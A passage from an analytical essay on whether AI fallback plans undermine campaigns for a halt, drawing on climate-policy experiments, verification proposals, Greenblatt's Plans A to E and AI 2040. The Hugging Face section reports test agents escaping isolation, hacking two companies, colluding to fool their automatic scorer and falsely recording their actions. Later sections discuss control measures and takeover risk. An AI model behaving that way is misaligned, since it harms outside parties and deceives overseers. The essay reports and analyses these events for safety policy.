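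Someone proposing a fallback plan could copy the first of these explanations by stating how much risk the plan would leave, as Shlegeris did. But participants in the experiment read the explanation just before they decided, and a minister may not read such a statement at that point. Halt campaigners could copy the second by presenting their own remedy as less burdensome, for instance by pointing out that the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI models.

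### Solar geoengineering as a climate fallback

Solar geoengineering resembles a fallback AI plan more closely than a nudge does. It would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Few people would choose it if emissions cuts were going well, and it carries serious risks. Critics have long feared that the mere prospect of it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

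Most experiments have not found that knowing about climate engineering weakens people's commitment to cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested whether more than 650 people would buy carbon offsets, which pay for emissions reductions elsewhere. People who had learned about aerosol injection, a form of climate engineering, did more to reduce emissions than people who had not. Austin and Converse (2021), in *In search of weakened resolve*, did not find the weakening effect either.

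In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) tested support for a more specific policy, a carbon tax starting at $15 a ton. They asked 1,571 American adults how they would vote on the tax, after giving a random half information about solar geoengineering. Of those who received the information, 68.7% supported the tax, compared with 65.5% of the others. This difference of 3.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.172). After adjusting for people's characteristics and opinions, they estimated that the information raised support by 3.5 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.040).

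The adjusted figure deserves some caution because two of the opinions were judgements about the tax that people gave after reading the information, which could have changed those judgements. The unadjusted result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 7.8, which still leaves little room for a drop as large as those in most of the nudge experiments.

The average also combines different responses. Support for the tax rose from about 80% to 86% among people with egalitarian views, but stayed at 46% among people who favoured social hierarchy. Geoengineering therefore did not give people who already disliked the tax a new reason to oppose it, but it did not persuade them to support it either.

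Studies of behaviour outside surveys suggest an effect close to zero. Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and found that mentioning geoengineering made little or no difference to their support for cutting emissions, except when the messenger or the message was extreme. In a laboratory game, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Having geoengineering available generally led players to cooperate more on cutting emissions.

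At least one experiment found a contrary result. In a 2019 study by Raimi and others, which Cherry and colleagues cite, presenting geoengineering as a major solution to climate change reduced support for emissions cuts.

### Why the two sets of results differ

One explanation is that a nudge comforts people because it offers them a way to help without paying much. Geoengineering may frighten them, because scientists seriously considering dimming the sun suggests that climate change is worse than many people thought. The result that Cherry and colleagues cite from Raimi fits this explanation, since calling geoengineering a major solution makes it sound more comforting.

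If this explanation is right, the effect of an AI fallback plan depends on what it says and how it is presented. In Hobbhahn's plan, companies keep their best models under military guard while they try to detect whether those models are deceiving them. A voter who learned that experts consider this necessary might well become more willing to support a halt. A company's statement that it has a safety framework and tests its models seems much more like the nudge.

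The experiments also differed in what people could choose. In the nudge experiments, participants could adopt the weaker policy, and many may have felt that doing so was enough. Cherry and colleagues only described geoengineering before holding a hypothetical vote on the tax. So a weaker measure may crowd out a stronger one only if the decision-maker can adopt it. That condition holds for Anthropic's draft bill but not for an independent researcher's plan.

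Both explanations suggest that company policies and mild legislation threaten a halt more than research on safeguards does. But both rest on comparisons between separate experiments with different participants, policies and questions, and a direct test could overturn either.

### Voluntary promises by companies

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can avoid strict laws by regulating themselves a little. The participants were voters, environmental activists and government officials, so this is one of the few experiments to include people directly involved in making rules. The researchers first measured support for strict measures such as a government ban on plastic, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), and then examined how people responded to companies' voluntary programmes.

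Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, even the activists, who had the most reason to suspect the companies' motives. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

The experiment makes it more believable that AI companies' responsible scaling policies, which were also voluntary, reduced demand for stricter rules, though nobody measured this at the time. It is less relevant to Hobbhahn's plan, which no company had promised to follow. If all the leading companies adopted his plan and advertised that they had, it would be much more like the programmes that Malhotra and colleagues tested.

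### Radical groups and their moderate allies

Research on protest addresses another part of the dispute, the fear that calls for a halt discredit people who want milder measures. The presence of more radical groups can raise or lower support for moderate ones, which is called a flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group whose demands and tactics varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more because it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

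A study of a protest campaign found a similar result. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 1,415 people before and after the campaign. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, within two weeks. This evidence comes from a real event, but it is weaker than a randomised experiment because the researchers could not keep a control group from hearing about the protest.

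Radical tactics can still hurt the cause as a whole. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which tactics such as blocking traffic or damaging property made people identify less with the movement and support its cause less. A moderate organisation can nonetheless gain supporters while the cause it shares with the radicals loses some.

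Most halt campaigns combine a radical demand with conventional tactics, such as briefings and street protests. If Simpson and colleagues are right that the effect comes from tactics rather than demands, asking for a halt should do little to make safety researchers look more reasonable. These experiments also don't support the fear that the demand alone will harm those researchers. Both conclusions could change if campaigners began blockading data centres.

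These studies don't measure the effect that halt campaigners worry about most, which is the effect of moderates on support for radicals. Another pair of experiments, on environmental activism, came closer by measuring support for both. Having a radical group alongside a moderate one raised support for the moderates in the first experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the second. People who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly. The radicals in these experiments used violence and destruction, so the result may not apply to a petition for a treaty.

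### From a carbon tax to a halt

Almost all of these experiments measure the views of ordinary people, but a halt would depend heavily on a few legislators and heads of government. The policy graduates and the officials in the study by Malhotra and colleagues behaved much like everyone else, which is some reason to think the findings apply to politicians. The charge that fallback work diverts money is about donors and researchers. None of the experiments asked donors to divide a budget between two remedies, so they don't show whether fallback work diverts funding.

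Public opinion may also be easier to change on AI than on climate. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and describe AI as an issue that is not yet strongly polarising. In the geoengineering experiment, people's worldviews largely determined their support for the tax. Fewer people have a settled view of superintelligence, so both reassuring and alarming plans could affect opinion more than they would on climate.

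The biggest difference between climate policy and an AI halt is that emissions can be cut by degrees. If a carbon tax loses some support, a government can pass a lower tax, which still does some good. A halt doesn't work without both the United States and China. A small loss of support for a halt could therefore make no difference, or it could decide whether the halt happens.

Suppose, for illustration, that a halt needs support from 60% of decision-makers, and that actual support when they decide is normally distributed around the level campaigners expect, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Suppose also that fallback plans reduce expected support by five points.

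| Expected support without fallback plans | Chance of reaching 60% | Chance after a five-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 45% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 50% | 31% |

The same five-point loss barely lowers the chance of a halt in the first case, but lowers it by 4.4 percentage points in the second and 19 in the third. In the pessimistic example of the insurance model, a loss of just over one point cancelled the benefit of fallback work. So an effect too small for most surveys to detect could matter, but only once a halt had become a serious possibility.

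Researchers could run the missing AI experiment with existing methods. One group would read about a proposed halt, a second would also read about a fallback plan, and a third would read the same plan with an estimate of the risk it leaves. Participants should be able to support both the halt and the fallback plan, since the nudge experiments also let people support both remedies. If about 60% of people initially supported a halt, roughly 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall in support. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 4,200 per group, or 12,600 in total, which is less than three times Hoes and Gilardi's sample.

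## How safety research and halt campaigns can help each other

The climate experiments measured how hearing about one remedy changes support for another. Safety researchers can also affect a halt campaign in ways that such experiments don't measure. For example, they can discover a danger that campaigners then describe to politicians.

### Evidence from the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation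 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August.

According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a few agents to be involved, but about 700 had worked together on the attack. She had thought they were trying to get the answers to their test, but most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and about 7% of the transcripts contained a false record of something an agent had done.

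Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her personal judgement, not a finding of the investigation. She later explained that she expected agents to be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, and that a takeover could plausibly follow.

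People who want a halt soon learned of the investigation. Senator Sanders invited Cotra to brief senators three weeks after the findings came out. That month, Andrea Miotti urged people not to wait for "another warning shot", a term Cotra's essay also used. On Team Human's website, the creator of the YouTube channel Joseph's Machines cites the July incident, in which "hundreds of AI models" hacked a real company, as the reason for signing.

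Most of these people might have used the incident even without the investigation. OpenAI's disclosure alone had already had a large effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. More than a thousand AI company employees signed a public statement on slowing AI development a month before the investigators published anything. The investigators added the number of agents and their motives, and gave senators an expert who had read the records herself.

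### Whether fixing a problem hides it

Safety work could also deprive campaigners of such evidence. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on a machine with no internet connection. If it had, nobody outside would have suffered an attack, but the public might never have learned that hundreds of agents had worked together to cheat. Cotra doubted that the world would get another warning this clear, because later agents could be better at hiding what they had done and companies "could paper over these problems".

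This objection applies mainly to measures that contain bad behaviour or train a model not to show it. Monitoring and outside investigations instead reveal behaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. If researchers remove the cause of a problem, its symptoms should disappear because the danger has gone. But politicians usually can't tell whether a model has been fixed or has learned to hide the problem.

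It would be better to make companies disclose AI misbehaviour, even when nobody outside is harmed, than to leave known weaknesses in place to provide warnings. Leaving them in place would be reckless. The next incident might hurt many people, or it might be too small for anyone to notice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Halt campaigners have good reason to back this request, because they would keep receiving evidence even as containment improved.

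The evidence currently depends on the companies' consent. The July investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. Anthropic was less open when METR assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a sceptical legislator would have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

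### Tools for checking an agreement

Researchers who develop verification methods can help both a halt and a coordinated slowdown, because both require inspectors to know where the large chip clusters are and what people are using them for.

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to watch. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC and the equipment maker ASML, and that large data centres need a lot of power and construction. Inspectors could combine reports and site visits, familiar from arms control, with newer methods, such as chips that report their location, connect only to approved partners, or record how much work they do running a finished model.

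Inspectors can also check declared jobs by rerunning them, as the MIRI draft proposes. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points to a finding that a model's internal calculations are exactly reproducible if the operator reports enough detail. If 5% of an operator's declared jobs were false and an inspector reran 60 chosen at random, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false job. But rerunning declared jobs would not detect an undeclared cluster.

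The two kinds of agreement also need different things, and some of the tools are much further along than others.

| Task | Needed for a halt | Needed for a coordinated slowdown | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large chip clusters | Yes | Yes | Feasible for large sites, doubtful for small ones |
| Checking what declared chips are doing | Yes | Yes | Methods proposed, but no international system uses them |
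| Measuring models against a cap | Only if the halt allows some training | Yes | Companies have measures but no agreed standard |
| Detecting secret research on better methods | Yes, increasingly as the halt goes on | Yes, or unused progress builds up | No reliable method between rival states |
| Judging whether the next step is safe | Only when lifting the halt | Repeatedly | No arrangement that rivals would clearly trust |

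Secret research is the main threat to a long halt. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow these efficiency gains by limiting experiments, but AI systems doing the research could speed them up. Carlsmith compares secret AI research to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued for years at many sites despite an international ban.

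He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. He also fears that a government could use the surveillance needed to rule out secret research to gain far too much power. Campaigners for a halt of several decades therefore have more to gain from privacy-preserving verification than campaigners for a short one.

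A slowdown creates a different problem, because someone has to approve each new step. An American developer would have to show its methods to an international body, whose staff might pass them to China. Companies within one country can show their secrets to a national regulator, but rival powers have no equally neutral body to use. A halt postpones this problem until states want to lift the halt.

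Verification tools can strengthen governments' will to slow down, because that will depends partly on what each side expects the other to do. This partly answers the objection to spending much on tools, which is that governments mostly lack the will to use them. Carlsmith concedes that better technology may do little if political will is the main obstacle. In one of his examples, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if both go slowly. Rushing looks better if the rival is going to rush, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which few governments would think worth it. Verification can help both countries go slowly by showing each what the other is doing. It can't do much about a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary and would rush regardless, so tools also depend on evidence of the kind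 METR collects.

### What safety researchers could do with more time

Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* describes three abilities that a civilisation needs to survive the arrival of powerful AI. Safety progress is its ability to develop more capable systems safely. Risk evaluation is its ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is its ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it. The aim is to avoid building systems more powerful than people know how to build safely.

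Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, risk evaluation is a weak torch for finding it, and restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear. The explorers need both the lamp and restraint, because waiting only helps if they can melt the slime, and they will still touch it if they walk faster than the lamp can melt it.

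An example with invented numbers shows how the abilities reinforce one another. Suppose the most powerful AI is 20 units of capability below the limit of what developers can build safely. Its capability grows by 10 units a month, and safety research raises the limit by 5 units a month.

| | Monthly growth in capability | Monthly rise in the safe limit | Months until AI passes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
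| No extra effort | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| More safety research | 10 | 7 | 6.7 |
| More restraint | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 7 | Never |

The extra safety research alone gains less than three months, but combined with restraint it removes the deadline. Good risk evaluation matters in every row. In the first row, if evaluators overestimated the safety margin by 10 units, developers would think they had six months but pass the real limit after four.

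Safety research also makes a long halt easier to justify. During a halt, people still die of ordinary causes, and humanity still faces threats such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove these risks. He estimates that an individual has about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects is about 0.1% a year. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years. But if safety research stopped making progress, waiting would prolong the other risks and do little to reduce the risk from AI, even if that risk were still very high. This reasoning assumes that people will eventually build superintelligence, which some supporters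 of a halt reject.

MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, object to the other half of the argument. They doubt that people of present intelligence can solve the problem, so they would use a halt to enhance human intelligence and leave the research to the enhanced people. If they are right, today's safety research adds little to the value of a halt. Carlsmith replies that this plan would probably take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. He expects a halt to become hard to enforce well before then. He would rather use the time for safety research done largely by AI systems. That research would need access to capable models and plenty of computing power.

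A halt could allow some of this. The MIRI draft lets companies keep running existing models, which are much better at research than the models available when MIRI wrote it. But training models that are even better at research would mean relaxing the halt, and campaigners would disagree about whether that was safe. Carlsmith favours serious work on restraint but disagrees that safety researchers should abandon everything else for it.

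### The pacing statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the means to slow AI down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

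A launch-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,300 by the autumn. In an early count, 546 signers worked at Anthropic (about 10% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google, including DeepMind (about 2%). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's xAI was absent from the list. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

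The statement was for employees of AI companies, so the absence of campaign groups doesn't show that they refused to support it. Some signers were open to a halt, including Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI employee, known online as viemccoy, signed despite opposing a stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. Both could support the statement because they wanted the option to slow down.

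Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the statement clause by clause, but said he was glad it existed and called it progress. He welcomed its candour about automated research and its request for help. He objected most to its soft language. He argued that if some experts gave a bridge a 2–20% chance of collapse and others gave it 90%, someone would close it, and its engineers would not begin by praising better commutes. He also thought the phrases "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" would make readers think ordinary methods could solve the problem. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

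Like critics of fallback plans, Soares worried about reassurance. Mowshowitz agreed with much of Soares's criticism and preferred his wording, but thought many people would not have signed the statement if it had used the word "stop". Even with the milder wording, according to Mowshowitz, many opponents ignored the difference between preparing for a slowdown and ordering one, and some called any groundwork for an agreement international tyranny.

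Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such statements influence governments. One compared the signers to the physicists who had built nuclear weapons but had little say in policy when they opposed them. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that officials know they can't judge the subject themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting. The second account is more hopeful for halt campaigners, who could use AI companies' own staff as witnesses when they brief politicians.

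### Measuring progress well enough to limit it

A pacing agreement needs some way to measure how far models have advanced. In November Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If the model gave the pieces of text that actually came next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

and a related measure, perplexity, is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations, and lower is better.

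Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Faster safety research would therefore let them advance sooner, as in Carlsmith's account. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the sole named author of its reply, published the company's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warned that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

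*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two problems that Anthropic raised with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards, which brings its own safety problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on pretraining loss could miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

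Three members of the AI Futures Project describe more difficulties in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear far less capable than the limit allows. An auditor would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Unused improvements in training methods could also accumulate, so a company that later broke the limit could quickly gain most of the capability it had forgone.

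They still supported the proposal, although they preferred other ways of slowing AI. They considered whether a limit on loss might crowd out better limits, and thought the benefit of having a real standard would most likely outweigh that risk. Lifland also wants a pause, so at least one person who wants much more than Pachocki's limit would accept it as a start.

The measure could also be useful in a halt, because a fixed limit on loss, unlike a cap on training compute, does not weaken as methods improve. But inspectors would need to examine the model and its training data, and the halt would still need separate limits on reinforcement learning.

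Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures that could cover some of the gaps, namely publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations internal access to check such figures. But it redacted parts of METR's assessment, which suggests that access will not be enough unless the evaluators can also publish what they find.

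### A public call for a slowdown

Team Human aims its statement at the general public. The creators behind it include the engineer Mark Rober, with 83 million YouTube subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with almost 26 million. Team Human says it demands "one thing", to slow down AI, but it also endorses the ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its website links to ControlAI's campaign as proof that lawmakers are starting to pay attention, and to *Pacing the Frontier* as proof that AI companies' employees want government help.

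Its plan uses much the same tools as the MIRI draft. Governments would track AI chips, and an international watchdog would check that the United States, China and other major countries were all slowing down. Halt campaigners can therefore support the plan without giving up their demand for a halt.

The risk for halt campaigners is that the short statement people sign mentions a slowdown but not the ban on smarter-than-human AI. A legislator could respond to the signatures by requiring a delay of a few weeks between models, then say that the public had got what it asked for. Campaigners could make this harder by asking Team Human to state how much slower AI development should be and what would have to happen before it sped up again.

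## Tiered plans that put a coordinated slowdown first

Tiered plans rank courses of action by how much political will each needs, meaning how much delay and expense governments and companies must accept for safety. States can sign an agreement that gives researchers years to work on safety if there is a great deal of political will, but if there is almost none, a handful of employees at one company may have to do what they can in the time left. A tiered plan covers both situations, so the same document can include the case for the best outcome and preparations for worse ones.

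The format partly answers Leahy and Gabe's complaint, because anyone who reads the whole document will see which option the authors prefer. It also lets authors recommend something they do not expect to happen. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Kokotajlo as saying "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to people who will probably not listen. A reluctant government could still ignore the ranking and choose the least demanding option.

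### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which describes five plans, A to E, for dealing with misalignment. Misalignment occurs when an AI ends up with goals its makers did not intend. Each successive plan needs less political will and gives safety researchers less lead time.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time | Safety work |
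|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI's abilities rise slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly makeshift handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Less than in Plan C | Getting research out of AI systems with limited computing power, and preparing a handoff that might be safe |
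| E | Almost nobody | Least of all | Hardly any, so the main task is to raise political will |

A handoff is the point at which people leave most of the remaining safety work to AI systems. Every plan that gets far enough includes one, but the time available to prepare for it varies. Ten years is 13 times as long as the nine months at the top of Plan C's range and 60 times as long as the two months at the bottom. Hobbhahn's imaginary company, which would accept a delay of up to three months, falls near the bottom of that range.

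In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo explains why the extra time might matter so much. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training with a different design. Like Bensinger, he doubts that developers could tell from tests when they had finished. He thinks all this would probably take more than a few months.

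Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of takeover rise from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most extra effort should go into Plans C and D, based on both the risk under each plan and the chance that the world ends up following it. He also emphasised how much depends on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that governments follow Plan A and a 70% chance that the world ends up in Plan C or D. Research that cut the risk under Plan A from 7% to 5% would lower total risk by 0.1 percentage points, while research that cut the risk under Plans C and D from 35% to 32% would lower it by 2.1 points.

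The same arithmetic can support a political campaign. Greenblatt's risk estimates for Plans E and A are 68 percentage points apart, so a campaign that moved one point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower total risk by 0.68 points. Moving about three points would lower it as much as the research on Plans C and D does in the example. Moving probability from Plan C would help less, because the risk there is already lower. Greenblatt's priorities therefore depend on how hard it is to create political will, which can't be determined from risk estimates alone.

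Halt campaigners have some reason to worry that fallback plans divert effort, because Greenblatt's conclusion shows that an author can rank an international agreement first and still advise most readers to work on something else. They have less reason to worry that his plans will reassure people, because he attached a risk estimate to each one, and the carbon tax experiments suggest that such candour might help.

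### How Plan A works in AI 2040

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, and the AI Futures Project published it on 9 July 2026. The organisation had earlier published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a race ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year story, but in it the US government makes good decisions. The AI Futures Project's launch post calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens.

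*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) is written as a story because, it argues, most AI policy proposals fall apart when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. It asks for rival proposals to be written out at the same length. Writing a story can reveal a missing step or an unpleasant side effect, but it cannot show that a real government would take the steps, and *Plan A* assumes that America will.

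In the Plan A scenario, AI disrupts enough jobs by 2028 to become the main issue in the US presidential election, and in 2029 the new president offers China a deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the authors think China would accept because its leaders would share many American fears about the speed of change and the risk of extinction. They would also be losing the AI race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

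Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. Inspectors then look for existing chips in giant data centres and trace the rest through sales records. The paper estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

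The other 1.5% equals all the AI computing capacity the world had about three and a half years earlier, if capacity doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI found in research cited by 80,000 Hours. Alexander reports that, by the group's calculations, a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. This is one reason the plan aims for superintelligence around 2040 instead of several decades later.

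Both countries then move their chips into licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can enter. Monitoring equipment shows each government what the other's chips are doing, though engineers would need another year or two to get it ready. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring might add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Each country regulates its own companies while the other watches, and no world regulator runs the system.

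Companies also have to publish how they do their research, including their model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private. Open research would let safety researchers everywhere build on one another's work, and it would let outsiders see what values a company had trained into its AI. It would also help rivals catch up, which is meant to prevent one to three companies from controlling all the best AI. In the plan's scenario, dozens of companies reach the frontier. American companies would lose their most valuable secrets, however, and the United States would lose much of its lead.

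Computing power keeps growing under the deal, so Kokotajlo worries about deal decline, in which an agreement collapses or loses much of its effect. A new race could then start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. If capacity kept doubling every seven months, a tenfold increase would take about two years and a hundredfold one just under four.

One proposal is to make data centres built after the deal easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new sites. Alternatively, the United States could build its sites in Mongolia and China could build its sites in Canada, where the rival could destroy the buildings without killing anyone or starting a world war. The proposal, called mutually assured compute destruction, is meant to return both sides to roughly where they stood before the deal.

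From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability cap that the two countries raise together, and people worldwide can use the results. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the cap when AI reaches about the level of the best human experts. Such AI would count as superintelligence by a broader definition, but the plan uses the word only for systems far beyond that level.

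During the pause, safety depends mainly on controlling the AI systems. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and testers keep trying to break the defences. The aim is to get safety research out of expert-level AI that people do not yet fully trust, and nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence.

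Kokotajlo thinks human researchers would probably need more than ten years to solve the problem without AI help, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years. Plan A still relies on AI researchers in a way that Scher and colleagues distrust, but it allows years for the work, and the pause can continue indefinitely if the research fails.

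In Plan A, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons around 2040, once researchers are very sure the systems are trustworthy. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to be sure. A legislator could support every earlier step of the plan but balk at this one.

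Even this slower world would change faster than any in history. In the story, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year, partly for security. If two equal economies grew at 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years, and the smaller country might well restart the race.

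### The alternatives to the deal

*AI 2040* also includes a short scenario for each of the president's four other options. Plan D is to do nothing, so companies automate AI research as fast as they can and governments put AI in charge of weapons and factories to stay ahead of China. In Plan C, "burn the lead", the United States adds only as many regulations and guardrails as it can without losing the race, which means a delay of a few months at most. Plan B combines this with attempts to hold China back, possibly by sabotaging its AI. Plan S is a full shutdown of frontier AI development, which the authors are sympathetic to but consider less stable than Plan A.

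Kokotajlo says that a government could choose Plan B, C or D at the outset or turn to it if talks fail. In the short scenarios for these plans, talks fail because the United States refuses to let China check whether Americans are complying with the deal. A president could decide to allow those checks. *AI 2040* therefore explains how to avoid needing its fallbacks, whereas Hobbhahn's plan assumed that nobody would stop racing and gave no such explanation.

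Although Greenblatt worked on both documents, the letters do not match.

| Letter | Greenblatt | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| A | International agreement with about ten years for safety work | US-China deal that delays superintelligence to 2040 |
| B | US government secures one to three years | United States slows down a little and tries to hold China back |
| C | Leading company spends two to nine months of its lead | US regulation costs a few months of the country's lead |
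| D | Small safety team with little support | Companies race as fast as they can |
| E | Almost no safety effort | Not used |
| S | Not used | Full shutdown |

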